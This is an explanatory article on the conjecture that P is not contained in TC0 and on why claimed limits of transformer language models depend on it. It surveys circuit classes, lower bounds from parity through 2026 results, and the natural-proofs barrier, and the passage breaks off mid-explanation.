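# The conjecture that P is not contained in TC0, and the claims about AI that depend on it

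## What does the conjecture say?

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, chiefly time and memory. One of its open conjectures is that one class of yes-or-no problems, P, is not contained in another, TC0. P consists of the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of n bits, the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. TC0 consists of the problems that very shallow circuits can solve if the circuits may be wide and their gates can count how many of their inputs are 1. If the conjecture is true, at least one problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time cannot be solved by any family of such circuits.

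Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. It matters for artificial intelligence because TC0 circuits can simulate how a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, produces one token (a word or part of a word). The proofs of many published claims about what language models cannot do therefore assume the conjecture or a stronger one.

The conjecture concerns whether serial work can be done in parallel. Some computations look like a long chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. The conjecture is, in effect, that for some problem in P, no polynomial amount of parallel counting can reduce the chain to a fixed number of rounds.

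### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate applies a simple function such as AND to the bits that reach it, and the output of the last gate is the answer. In the lecture notes *An Overview of Circuit Complexity*, Williams (2011) relates the two usual measures of a circuit to running time. Size is the number of gates, and it roughly matches the time a single processor would need to evaluate the circuit. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. It is the better guide to running time when there are many processors, because gates on the same level can be evaluated at once, but a gate can't be evaluated until the gates that feed it have been.

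A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. "Polynomial size" means that the number of gates is at most some fixed power of n. "Constant depth" means that every circuit in the family has depth at most some number, such as 3 or 3 million, that does not depend on n.

The conjecture is that P contains a problem that threshold circuits of depth d and size p(n) get wrong at some input lengths n, for every constant d and every polynomial p. Williams notes that every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits if their depth may also grow, so the conjecture is about depth. It is meaningful only as n grows, because for any single length a depth-two circuit can list all the inputs whose answer is yes, using up to about 2ⁿ gates.

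### Why the kind of gate decides the question

AC0 is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. The analogue of the conjecture for AC0, that P is not contained in AC0, is a theorem. The parity problem, deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd, is in P, and researchers proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC0.

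We can replace those gates with threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a fixed value. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Arithmetic and Threshold Circuits*, note that AND and OR are special cases. An OR gate checks whether at least one input is 1, and an AND gate with s inputs checks whether at least s of them are. Thresholds between 1 and s provide the extra power. For example, a majority gate, which outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1, computes a function that no AC0 circuit family can. Barrington and Maciel also compare threshold gates to neurons, which fire when their incoming voltages add up to more than some threshold.

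Threshold gates can compute parity in two layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives the standard circuit. The first layer has n gates, T1 to Tn, and gate Tk outputs 1 when at least k of the input bits are 1. The second layer has a single gate that outputs 1 when T1 − T2 + T3 − T4 + ... is at least 1, which happens exactly when the number of 1s in the input is odd.

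Take n = 4 and the input 1011, which has three ones. T1, T2 and T3 output 1, and T4 outputs 0. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the circuit outputs 1, and three is indeed odd. Changing the remaining 0 to a 1 switches T4 on, the sum drops to 0, and so does the output. Only the number of ones matters, so five rows cover all sixteen inputs:

| Ones in the input | T1, T2, T3, T4 | T1 − T2 + T3 − T4 | Output |
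|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The construction works for every n. If the input has s ones, the first-layer gates that output 1 are exactly T1 through Ts, and their alternating sum is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. The circuit has depth two and uses n + 1 gates, so 100 bits require 101 gates. A depth-two circuit that is an OR of ANDs needs a separate AND gate for each input with an odd number of ones, or 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) AND gates for 100 bits.

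A single threshold gate cannot compute parity. *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) explains that changing an input of a threshold gate from 0 to 1 can only push the output in one direction, set by the sign of that input's weight. The same change can push parity in either direction, because an extra 1 switches the count of 1s between even and odd.

Hajnal and colleagues use a similar device for any function that depends only on the number of ones in the input. If the circuit should output 1 for k particular counts, the first layer has two gates for each such count s, one for "at least s ones" and one for "at most s ones". Both gates output 1 if the true count equals s, and exactly one does otherwise. The first layer therefore produces k + 1 ones when the true count is on the list and k when it is not, so a last gate with threshold k + 1 outputs 1 only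 for counts on the list. For example, if the circuit should recognise when the number of ones among four bits is a multiple of three, the list is 0 and 3. An input with two ones switches on two of the four first-layer gates, and an input with three ones switches on three.

Several kinds of threshold gate define the same class, TC0. Negative weights are unnecessary, since subtracting T2 has the same effect as adding the opposite of T2 and raising the threshold by one. Adding constant inputs turns an equal-weight gate with any threshold into a majority gate, as Sarma and Liang (2009) show in their lecture notes. For example, "at least 3 of 4 bits" is the majority of six bits if the two new ones are always 0, and "at least 1 of 4" is the majority of six if the two new ones are always 1. Hajnal and colleagues add that even enormous weights leave the class unchanged.

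TC0 is a strong class. According to Hajnal and colleagues, its circuits can multiply and divide n-bit numbers, sort n such numbers, and multiply all n of them together. A proof of the conjecture has to show that circuits able to do all this in a fixed number of layers still cannot solve every problem in P.

### The classes between AC0 and P

Three more classes, ACC0, NC1 and L, fill in the picture. All the circuits in this table have polynomial size.

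| Class | What solves its problems |
|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs per gate |
| ACC0 | The same, plus gates that check whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of a fixed number |
| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits of threshold gates |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth proportional to log n, with at most two inputs per gate |
| L | A program whose working memory is proportional to log n bits, apart from the input, which it can only read |
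| P | A program that runs in polynomial time |

Each class contains the one above it:

AC0 ⊆ ACC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

This holds for the uniform versions of the circuit classes, in which one simple algorithm produces all the circuits of a family.

The first inclusion holds because ACC0 only adds gates to AC0. The second follows from the counting device above. Each added gate tests whether a count is a multiple of m, which depends only on the count, so two layers of threshold gates can replace it.

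The third inclusion, TC0 in NC1, requires a trick, because a gate with two inputs cannot count n bits at once. Adding the bits in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on, takes about log n rounds. Each addition has carries to propagate, so the total depth grows like log n times log log n, slightly more than NC1 allows. Sarma and Liang avoid propagating the carries in each round by replacing three numbers with two that have the same sum. The first records each binary column's sum without its carry, and the second records the carries, shifted one place to the left. For example, 7, 5 and 1 become 3 and 10. Every column is computed independently, so the step has constant depth. Each round removes about a third of the numbers, so after a number of rounds proportional to log n only two remain, and these are added in the ordinary way.

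NC1 is contained in L because a program can evaluate the circuit one branch at a time, storing only its current path and the values it has found along the way. This takes memory proportional to log n. L is contained in P because a memory of that size has only polynomially many possible states, and a program that halts can never repeat a state, so it must finish in polynomial time.

Parity is outside AC0 but in every larger class in the chain. For each of the remaining links, nobody has proved that the larger class contains a problem outside the smaller one. Consider constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is a multiple of six. In 2011 Williams wrote that these circuits might, as far as anyone could show, be as powerful as polynomial-size circuits of any depth, a possibility Williams called "ridiculous".

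AI systems settled many old problems in theoretical computer science in the autumn of 2026, but they did not close this gap. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI's October catalogue of results, has 40 headings for theoretical computer science, and none is about separating TC0 from NC1 or P. In November Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far. But Fortnow explained that such circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

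### One problem that stands for all of P

To prove the conjecture, it would be enough to show that one particular problem in P, the circuit value problem, is not in TC0. Its input is a description of a Boolean circuit and a value for each of the circuit's input bits, and the task is to find the circuit's output.

A small instance of the circuit value problem has three input bits and three gates: g1 is x1 AND x2, g2 is NOT g1, and g3 is g2 OR x3. If the input bits are 1, 1, 0, then g1 outputs 1, so g2 outputs 0 and g3 outputs 0. Evaluating the gates in order always gives the correct output and takes polynomial time, so the problem is in P.

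The circuit value problem is also as hard as any problem in P. Every other problem in P has polynomial-size circuits. Given an n-bit input x, a very simple procedure can write out the circuit for length n and attach x to it. Evaluating that circuit on x solves the original problem for x. Such a translation is called a reduction, and a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. AC0 circuits can carry out the reduction described here. If TC0 contained the circuit value problem, a threshold circuit could therefore translate any problem in P and then solve it, all in constant depth. So the conjecture is true exactly when the circuit value problem has no constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits.

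Threshold circuits of constant depth can evaluate an input circuit level by level if its depth stays below a fixed limit. But the input circuit may be nearly as deep as it is large, and the depth of the threshold circuit cannot grow to match. The conjecture is that no family of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can evaluate every input circuit.

A restricted form of the problem, evaluating formulas, is complete for NC1. A circuit is a formula, like an expression with brackets, if the output of every gate feeds only one other gate.

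### Uniform and non-uniform circuits

In a non-uniform circuit family, the circuit for 1,001 bits can be unrelated to the circuit for 1,000 bits, and no algorithm has to exist that produces the circuits for all lengths. Such a family can therefore decide a problem that no algorithm can solve. For example, the circuit for length n could ignore its input and output 1 exactly when the nth program in some standard list eventually halts. Each circuit would be trivial because its output is constant. *CRANE* (2025), a paper on language models that gives a short account of threshold circuits, calls non-uniform families unrealizable as a model of computation for this reason.

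In a uniform family, one simple algorithm generates every circuit. A common requirement is that a program with memory proportional to log n can print the circuit for inputs of length n. Williams also describes a stricter requirement, that an algorithm given n and a gate's number can output the gate's type and connections in time proportional to log n. Barrington and Maciel prove that, under this stricter requirement, the problems in TC0 are the ones definable by first-order formulas that may use "for most x" as well as "for all x" and "there is an x".

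The distinction between uniform and non-uniform circuits explains why the conjecture is stated as "TC0 does not contain P" instead of the simpler "TC0 and P differ". For uniform circuits the two statements are equivalent, because P contains uniform TC0. Non-uniform TC0 contains undecidable problems, so it trivially differs from P. The open question is whether it contains every problem in P.

Every uniform family is also a non-uniform family, with a simple generator. So if non-uniform threshold circuits cannot solve some problem in P, uniform ones cannot either, and the non-uniform conjecture implies the uniform one. Nobody has proved the converse. Small, shallow circuits for the circuit value problem might exist at every input length even if no efficient procedure can find them. From here on, "the conjecture" means the non-uniform version unless otherwise stated.

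A remark by Williams about the circuits with gates for multiples of six shows how much this freedom adds to the difficulty. If an efficient algorithm had to generate the circuits, it would be easy to prove that they cannot solve every problem solvable in exponential time. Without that requirement, Williams could not prove this in 2011.

### Stronger and weaker assumptions

Papers that need an assumption like this use different ones. Some assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, some that NC1 does not contain P, and some that L and P differ. These assumptions are related through the inclusions between the classes.

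If TC0 and NC1 differ, the conjecture follows. If the conjecture were false, TC0 would contain all of P, including formula evaluation. Every problem in NC1 reduces to formula evaluation, so TC0 would also contain NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

The assumption that NC1 does not contain P implies the conjecture even more directly. TC0 lies inside NC1, so a problem in P that is outside NC1 is also outside TC0.

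L contains uniform TC0, so if L and P differ, uniform TC0 cannot contain P. This would prove the uniform version of the conjecture but not the non-uniform version, because non-uniform circuits may use information that no program with small memory could compute. Proving the non-uniform version this way requires a stronger assumption, that small-memory programs can't solve some problem in P even when they receive a hint of polynomial length for each input length.

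None of these implications is known to hold in reverse. TC0 might equal NC1 while P contains problems outside both, or L might equal P while constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve every problem in either. The conjecture would still be true in both cases. It is false only if all the classes from TC0 to P are equal, so that threshold circuits of some constant depth could evaluate any formula, do the work of any small-memory program and carry out any polynomial-time computation. That makes it the safest assumption in the family, and its uniform version is safer still.

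The conjecture is the safer assumption, but less follows from it. If it is true, threshold circuits cannot solve the circuit value problem or any other problem complete for P. Formula evaluation, an easier task, might still be in TC0. Proving that it is not requires assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

P versus NP, the most famous question about P, does not belong to this ordering. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Some of these problems may lie outside P, and the question is whether a computer can also find their solutions in polynomial time. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) described the question as still open, with no good approach in sight. The conjecture about TC0 concerns how far parallel work can speed up problems already in P. Neither this conjecture nor P ≠ NP is known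 to imply the other.

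## Which limits of constant-depth circuits have been proved?

The newest lower bound for circuits with threshold gates dates from the autumn of 2026. Tomar proved that certain two-layer circuits need exponentially many gates to compute the inner product of two n-bit strings, which means deciding whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd (reported in Zhou, 2026, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*). The first layer consists of threshold gates with any weights. The output gate adds their weighted outputs, either exactly or modulo a fixed odd prime, and the sum must equal the answer, 0 or 1, on every input.

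If the output gate is a threshold gate, the sum only has to fall on the correct side of a cutoff. For such two-layer circuits with unrestricted weights, the best known lower bound is about n^2.5 gates, and it applies to a problem in a class far larger than P. In general, as circuits get closer to TC0, the known lower bounds get smaller or the problems they apply to get harder.

### Parity and circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates

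Furst, Saxe and Sipser in 1981, and Ajtai in 1983, proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Yao and then Håstad raised the lower bound on circuit size from superpolynomial to exponential. Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of depth d needs 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, where Ω hides a constant factor.

The proof fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. This usually makes the output of a gate with many inputs constant. Suppose each bit stays free with probability 1/10 and otherwise becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. If any input to an AND gate becomes 0, the gate outputs 0 whatever the free bits are. For a gate with 100 inputs, the chance that no input becomes 0 is 0.55^100, or about 10^−26.

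Gates with few inputs often survive a random restriction, and Håstad's switching lemma deals with them. It shows that after the restriction, one can almost always rewrite an OR of small ANDs as an AND of small ORs. If the next layer up consists of AND gates, the two adjacent layers of ANDs merge, so the circuit loses a layer.

Parity does not get simpler in the same way. Once some bits are fixed, the parity of the whole string is either the parity of the free bits or its opposite. Repeating the restriction eventually leaves a depth-two circuit, say an OR of small ANDs, that has to compute the parity of the bits still free. Each AND must depend on every free bit. If an AND did not depend on some bit, then flipping that bit when the AND outputs 1 would change the parity but leave the circuit's output at 1.

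Counting the free bits gives the size bound. For a circuit with S gates, let k be log S. After the first thinning, the remaining gates have about k inputs, and each later round leaves about one bit in k free. After d − 2 such rounds, about n/k^(d−2) bits are free, and gates with k inputs must each take all of them as input. So n/k^(d−2) is at most about k, and k is therefore at least about n^(1/(d−1)).

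Parity has circuits of matching size, so nobody can improve this bound for parity. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) extends the matching construction to majority and to every other function that depends only on the number of ones in its input. A larger bound therefore requires a function that depends on more than that number, and for four decades nobody had proved such a bound for any explicit function.

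An OpenAI paper improved the lower bound on circuit size for depth three in 2026, and Chukhin soon extended the improvement to every fixed depth. In *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, Li and Zhong (2026) then proved a lower bound of 2^Ω((n log n)^(1/(d−1))) for three explicit functions, where n is the number of input bits and d is the depth. One of these functions takes three lists of bits, x, y and z, and outputs the parity of all the products x_i · y_j · z_(i+j). For a million input bits and depth three, the exponent rises from about 1,000 to about 4,500 if one ignores constant factors.

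The newer proofs still use random restrictions, but they end by showing that what remains of the function has almost no correlation with any AND of small ORs. They must rule out every such formula at once, which is easier when there are fewer to consider. Chukhin describes each formula by its ORs. Li and Zhong split it into pieces and describe each piece by a short list of inputs that satisfy it, even when the piece has a great many ORs. These shorter descriptions extend the argument to ORs with about log n inputs, up from about log n / log log n in Chukhin's proof.

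Li and Zhong also bound the accuracy of circuits that may make mistakes. For one of their functions, depth-three circuits with up to 2^(n^(2/5)) gates are correct on at most half of all inputs plus an exponentially small fraction, which is hardly better than guessing.

### Adding gates that count modulo a prime

Parity is no longer hard if the circuit can use parity gates. AC0[p] is AC0 with added gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of p. In 1987 Razborov proved that AC0[2] circuits need exponential size to compute majority. Smolensky proved the same year that, for any two different primes p and q, AC0[p] circuits need exponential size to count modulo q. Williams recounts both results in a 2011 guest article for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 71*.

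Both proofs turn the circuit into a polynomial. In arithmetic modulo 2, a parity gate is a plain sum, which is a polynomial of degree one. An exact polynomial for an OR gate has a degree as high as the number of inputs, so the proof uses an approximate one. Pick a random subset of the gate's inputs and add them modulo 2. If all the inputs are 0, the sum is 0. If at least one of them is 1, the sum is 1 with probability one half. Now take k such random sums, s1 to sk, and form

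1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)...(1 − sk)

This polynomial has degree k, and for any given input it is wrong with probability at most 2^−k. With twenty sums, the probability of error is below one in a million, however many inputs the gate has. The same construction works for AND gates, with 0 and 1 exchanged.

Substituting the polynomials into one another layer by layer multiplies their degrees, so a circuit of depth d becomes a polynomial of degree at most k^d. If k is slightly larger than log S, the errors of all S gates together affect only a small fraction of the inputs. A polynomial-size circuit therefore agrees on almost all inputs with a polynomial of degree at most a power of log n.

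A polynomial that agrees with majority on, say, 90 per cent of inputs has degree at least on the order of √n. With a polynomial of much lower degree, one could write every function on those inputs as a polynomial of degree barely above n/2, but there are more functions than such polynomials. So (log S)^d is at least about √n, which gives S ≥ 2^Ω(n^(1/(2d))).

A single threshold gate can compute majority, so Razborov's theorem implies that TC0 is not contained in AC0[2]. The theorem limits only circuits that lack threshold gates.

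### Counting modulo six

The polynomial argument needs a prime modulus. Modulo 6, the product of 2 and 3 is 0, and the algebra behind the degree bound fails. Williams explains that having mod-6 gates is equivalent to having both mod-2 and mod-3 gates in the same circuit. A mod-6 gate can be built from the other two because a count is a multiple of six exactly when it is a multiple of both two and three. Conversely, connecting every input to a mod-6 gate three times makes it test for multiples of two, and connecting every input twice makes it test for multiples of three.

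Each of the two kinds of gate is weak on its own, but before Williams's work of 2010 and 2011, nobody could prove limits on circuits that contain both. It had not been ruled out that such circuits could solve every problem in EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time by a program that can also get instant answers to NP questions. In 2011 it was still unknown whether constant-depth circuits made only of mod-6 gates could efficiently compute even an OR.

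Williams proved that ACC0 does not contain NEXP. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, consists of problems whose solutions can be up to exponentially long and can be checked by a program in exponential time. One of the hardest problems in NEXP is a compressed form of satisfiability. The input is a small circuit that outputs the i-th bit of an enormous logical formula when given the number i, and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes the formula true. By Williams's theorem, no family of polynomial-size ACC0 circuits solves this problem. For EXP^NP, the lower bound is larger, at 2^(n^δ) gates, where δ is positive and depends on the circuits' depth.

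Williams found an algorithm for testing whether an ACC0 circuit ever outputs 1 that is slightly faster than trying every input. He showed that such an algorithm rules out small ACC0 circuits for NEXP. Razborov's proof instead analyses the gates.

In 2018, Murray and Williams proved that ACC0 does not contain the smaller class NQP, whose problems have solutions that a program can check in quasi-polynomial time, 2^((log n)^k) for a fixed k. The theorem still holds if the circuits have an extra bottom layer of threshold gates. The open-problem catalogue entry *Push the ACC0 lower-bound frontier below NQP* lists several later refinements. Chen and Ren found a problem in NQP whose answers polynomial-size ACC0 circuits cannot guess noticeably better than chance. Chen, Lyu and Williams proved bounds that hold at almost all input lengths, whereas earlier bounds held only at infinitely many. Chen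 extended the size bound for NEXP to all sub-half-exponential functions, roughly those that stay below exponential when applied twice.

NQP is much larger than P. For an input of a million bits, a polynomial running time of n² is about 2^40 steps, while NQP allows running times such as 2^((log n)²), which is about 2^400 steps. NQP also lets a program check a given solution instead of having to find one. No lower bound of this kind is known for a problem in NP, let alone in P.

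Nobody has proved that ACC0 does not contain P. ACC0 could also contain TC0, because nobody has proved that ACC0 circuits cannot compute majority. *Low-Degree Torus Approximations of the AND Function and ACC0 Circuits* (2026) lists a superpolynomial lower bound for majority as open and studies a possible substitute for Razborov's polynomials, in which only the value modulo 1 matters. If majority requires high enough degree in this setting, ACC0 does not contain it. So far, the required degree bound has been proved only for symmetric polynomials, which treat all input bits alike.

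### Two layers of threshold gates

Hajnal and colleagues proved the oldest exponential bound for threshold circuits, which is also about the inner product. Depth-two circuits need exponentially many gates to compute it if their weights are whole numbers no larger than a polynomial in n.

Suppose the output gate outputs 1 exactly when at least t of the m gates in the first layer do. Then at least t first-layer gates output 1 on every yes input, and at most t − 1 do on every no input. A random yes input therefore switches on at least one more gate, on average, than a random no input. This difference is spread over m gates, so at least one of them is more likely to output 1 on a random yes input than on a random no input, by a margin of at least 1/m.

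No threshold gate with small weights can distinguish the yes and no inputs of the inner product that well. Each input is a pair of strings, x and y, and we can group the strings x by how much they contribute to the gate's weighted sum. If there are W different contributions, the inputs on which the gate outputs 1 form at most W blocks, each consisting of all pairs of an x from one set and a y from another. Lindsey's lemma shows that the numbers of yes and no inputs in any such block differ by at most 2^(3n/2), while there are 2^(2n) inputs in total. The gate's advantage is therefore at most about 2W/2^(n/2), so m must be at least about 2^(n/2)/(2W).

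For two strings of 100 bits and first-layer gates with equal weights, W is 101, and the two-layer circuit needs more than five trillion gates. With a third layer, 201 gates are enough. One hundred AND gates mark the positions where both strings have a 1, and the parity circuit from the previous section uses the other 101. The inner product therefore separates depth two from depth three, but it is not a hard problem for TC0 as a whole.

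The argument also depends on the limit on the weights. With very large weights, almost every string x can make its own contribution to the sum, so W becomes exponential and the bound disappears. For depth-two circuits with unrestricted weights in both layers, all the known bounds are polynomial:

| Who proved it | Gates needed | Where the hard problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| Kane and Williams, 2016 | n^(1.5−ε) | P |
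| Tamaki; Alman, Chan and Williams, 2016 | n^(2−ε) | E^NP |
| Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026 | n^(2.5−ε) | E^NP |

Here ε is any positive constant, and E^NP is the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n) with instant answers to NP questions. The last row is from *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026). Until it appeared in March, nobody had ruled out circuits with n^2.001 gates.

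These results also rely on restrictions, which affect threshold gates less than AND gates. If 10,000 of the inputs to a majority gate on 10,001 bits are fixed at random, the last bit matters only if exactly 5,000 of them are 1, which has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. In general, a threshold gate on n bits stays undecided with a probability of roughly 1/√n when few bits are free. A restriction therefore leaves about n² of n^2.5 threshold gates undecided, but eliminates almost all wide AND gates.

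Chen and colleagues needed an algorithm that estimates how often such a circuit outputs 1 and runs slightly faster than checking all 2ⁿ inputs. Williams's method turns such an algorithm into a lower bound. The earlier algorithms approximate an output gate with m inputs by a polynomial of degree about √m, and they save time only if that degree is below n, so m has to stay below n². Fixing some of the input bits first brings a circuit with n^(2.5−ε) gates under this limit for most settings of those bits. But each setting leaves a different circuit, and computing a new polynomial for every one would use up all the time saved. Chen and colleagues found that a quasi-polynomial number of polynomials covers all the settings, so the algorithm can prepare a table for each polynomial and then look up the results. It skips the few settings that leave too many gates, which adds only a small error to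 the estimate.

Even so, depth-two circuits with n³ threshold gates might solve every problem in E^NP, as far as anyone can show.

### Threshold circuits of any constant depth

In 1997, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved a lower bound on the number of wires, rather than gates, that holds at every constant depth. According to the catalogue entry *TC0 wires*, a threshold circuit of depth d needs n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, where c is about 2.41. The proof again fixes part of the input. If a circuit has too few wires, fixing some of the bits to suitable values makes its output constant while other bits are still free. Parity still depends on every free bit, so the circuit does not compute it.

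The exponent falls quickly towards 1 as the depth grows. For a million input bits, and ignoring constant factors, the bound gives:

| Depth | Wires needed, as a power of n | Wires for a million bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^1.172 | 10.8 million |
| 3 | n^1.071 | 2.7 million |
| 5 | n^1.012 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | n^1.00015 | 1.002 million |

A circuit needs a million wires to read its whole input, and at depth ten the theorem raises that minimum by about 0.2 per cent. The bound for parity cannot be improved much, because threshold circuits can compute parity with a number of wires given by the same formula with a different constant. Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan strengthened the theorem in a different way in 2016 by showing that circuits with slightly more than n wires compute parity correctly only a little more often than chance.

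A stronger bound might hold for a problem other than parity. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that TC0 differs from NC1 if some NC1-complete problem, such as formula evaluation, has a bound of this form for every constant c above 1. With c = 1.1, for example, the bound at depth ten would be about n^1.39. As of August 2026, nobody had proved a bound with c below 2.41 for parity or for any NC1-complete problem.

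No one has proved a superpolynomial lower bound on the size of TC0 circuits for any problem in P, NP or even NEXP, so TC0 might contain all of NEXP. The catalogue entry on ACC0 listed whether it does as an open question in August 2026, and none of the bounds from that autumn settles it.

To find a class known to lie outside TC0, one has to go beyond NEXP. In the 2011 article, Williams gave MA_EXP as an example. It is like NEXP, except that the program checking the solution may use random bits and has to be right only with high probability. A theorem from 1998 shows that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem in MA_EXP, so MA_EXP also lies outside TC0. The proof uses nothing specific to threshold gates or constant depth.

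### General circuits and the bound of November 2026

Until November 2026, the best lower bounds for problems in P on circuits of two-input gates with no depth limit were linear. Li and Yang proved a bound of about 3.1n gates in 2022, and Mishra and Santhanam raised it to about 4n in 2026. The second section of *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which OpenAI posted on 24 November, leads to the first superlinear bound for a problem in P.

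The problem is element distinctness, deciding whether all the words in a list are different. The list has 2^w words of 2w bits each, or n = 2w · 2^w bits in total. With w = 10, that is 1,024 words of 20 bits, or 20,480 bits. Every circuit for the problem needs on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some η above 0 that the proof does not determine. Zhou credits Weis with making this consequence explicit. According to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams drew attention to it in *New Scientist* on 4 December and described such a bound as a long-standing barrier.

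The proof translates a circuit into a network of small tables. Each gate becomes a table with a 1 for every consistent combination of input and output bits and a 0 for every other combination. For example, the table of an AND gate has a 1 for inputs 1 and 1 with output 1, and a 0 for the same inputs with output 0. When the circuit's input is fixed and its final output is required to be 1, each assignment of bits to the internal wires selects one entry from each table. The product of these entries is 1 if the assignment is consistent with all the gates and 0 otherwise. At most one assignment is consistent, so the sum of the products over all assignments is 1 if the circuit outputs 1 and 0 otherwise.

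Go Check Yourself proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that a circuit with s gates can be translated into a network of at most n + 3s + 2 tables. OpenAI's theorem is that any network of this kind that computes element distinctness is larger than n · w^η, even if its tables do not correspond to gates. The circuit bound follows because w is proportional to log n.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October had already led to a similar bound, Ω(n√(log n)) gates, but for a problem in the much larger class E^NP and only at infinitely many input lengths. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) extends this bound to circuits that also contain up to a small constant times n/log n gates whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are one, such as majority gates. TC0 circuits may have any polynomial number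 of such gates.

The conjecture requires ruling out circuits of size n², n^100 and every other polynomial, so a barely superlinear bound falls far short of it. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20. If η were 1/2, the new bound would exceed a linear one by a factor of about 4.5, whereas n² exceeds n by a factor of a million. Even a bound of n^(1+ε) gates, for some fixed ε above 0 and an explicit problem in NP, is on Zhou's list of open problems.

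Element distinctness is in AC0, and so in TC0, because a constant-depth circuit can compare every pair of words at the same time and use a final gate to check that no two matched. For this reason too, no bound on the number of two-input gates it needs can show that threshold circuits fail to solve some problem in P.

The bound has a modest consequence for threshold circuits. Roughly 5m two-input gates are enough to build a majority gate with m inputs, so a circuit of majority gates for element distinctness needs on the order of n(log n)^η wires at any depth. At constant depth, the bound that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved for parity grows faster than this.

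The main theorem of OpenAI's paper gives a much larger bound, but for circuits that operate on numbers instead of bits. Such a circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions to multiply two n × n matrices. Gasarch notes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody has proved a corresponding bound for Boolean circuits.

The table lists, for each class of circuits, the smallest class of problems that it provably does not contain. The circuits have polynomial size unless the table gives another limit.

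| Circuit class | Smallest class known to lie outside it | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AC0[2], because of parity | 1981 |
| AC0[p] for a prime p | AC0[q] for any other prime q | 1987 |
| Depth-two threshold circuits with small weights | AC0[2], because of the inner product | 1993 |
| ACC0 | NQP | 2018 |
| TC0 | MA_EXP | 1998 |
| Circuits of any depth | MA_EXP | 1998 |
| Circuits of any depth with two-input gates and linear size | AC0, because of element distinctness | 2026 |

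## Why has nobody proved it for threshold circuits?

The lower-bound proofs for AC0 and AC0[p] each also yield a fairly fast test that accepts most functions and rejects every function with small circuits in the class. A test like that for TC0 would break cryptographic functions that most researchers trust, so these methods probably cannot prove the conjecture. Williams's method for ACC0 avoids this problem, but it requires a faster satisfiability algorithm, and nobody has found one for polynomial-size threshold circuits with three layers.

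### Natural proofs

Razborov and Rudich described the obstacle in 1994. They considered properties that a function of n bits may or may not have, and tests that read the function's truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. They called a property natural against a circuit class if it meets these conditions:

- It is constructive: an algorithm can tell from the truth table whether a function has the property, in time polynomial in the length of the table. For functions of n bits, this means time 2^O(n).
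- It is large: a sizeable share of all functions, say half, have it.
- It is useful: no function with polynomial-size circuits in the class has it.

The random-restriction proof for parity contains such a property. A function has it if no way of fixing all but k of its input bits makes the function constant. Parity has this property, and for a suitable k, functions with small AC0 circuits do not. Testing for it is fast by the standard above, because each bit is fixed to 0, fixed to 1 or left free. That gives at most 3ⁿ cases to check, which is about the 1.6th power of the truth table's length.

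Almost all functions have the property too. For n = 20 and k = 6, there are about 635 million ways to fix 14 bits and leave six free. Each leaves a smaller table of 64 outputs, and for a random function the outputs in that table are all equal with probability 2^−63. The chance that this happens in at least one of the tables is below one in ten billion.

A natural property against TC0 would break every pseudorandom function that TC0 circuits can compute. In a pseudorandom function family, a secret key of m bits selects one function. An attacker who doesn't know the key may ask for the function's outputs on any inputs, but should be unable to tell it apart from a function whose outputs are coin flips. With a natural property, the attack works as follows:

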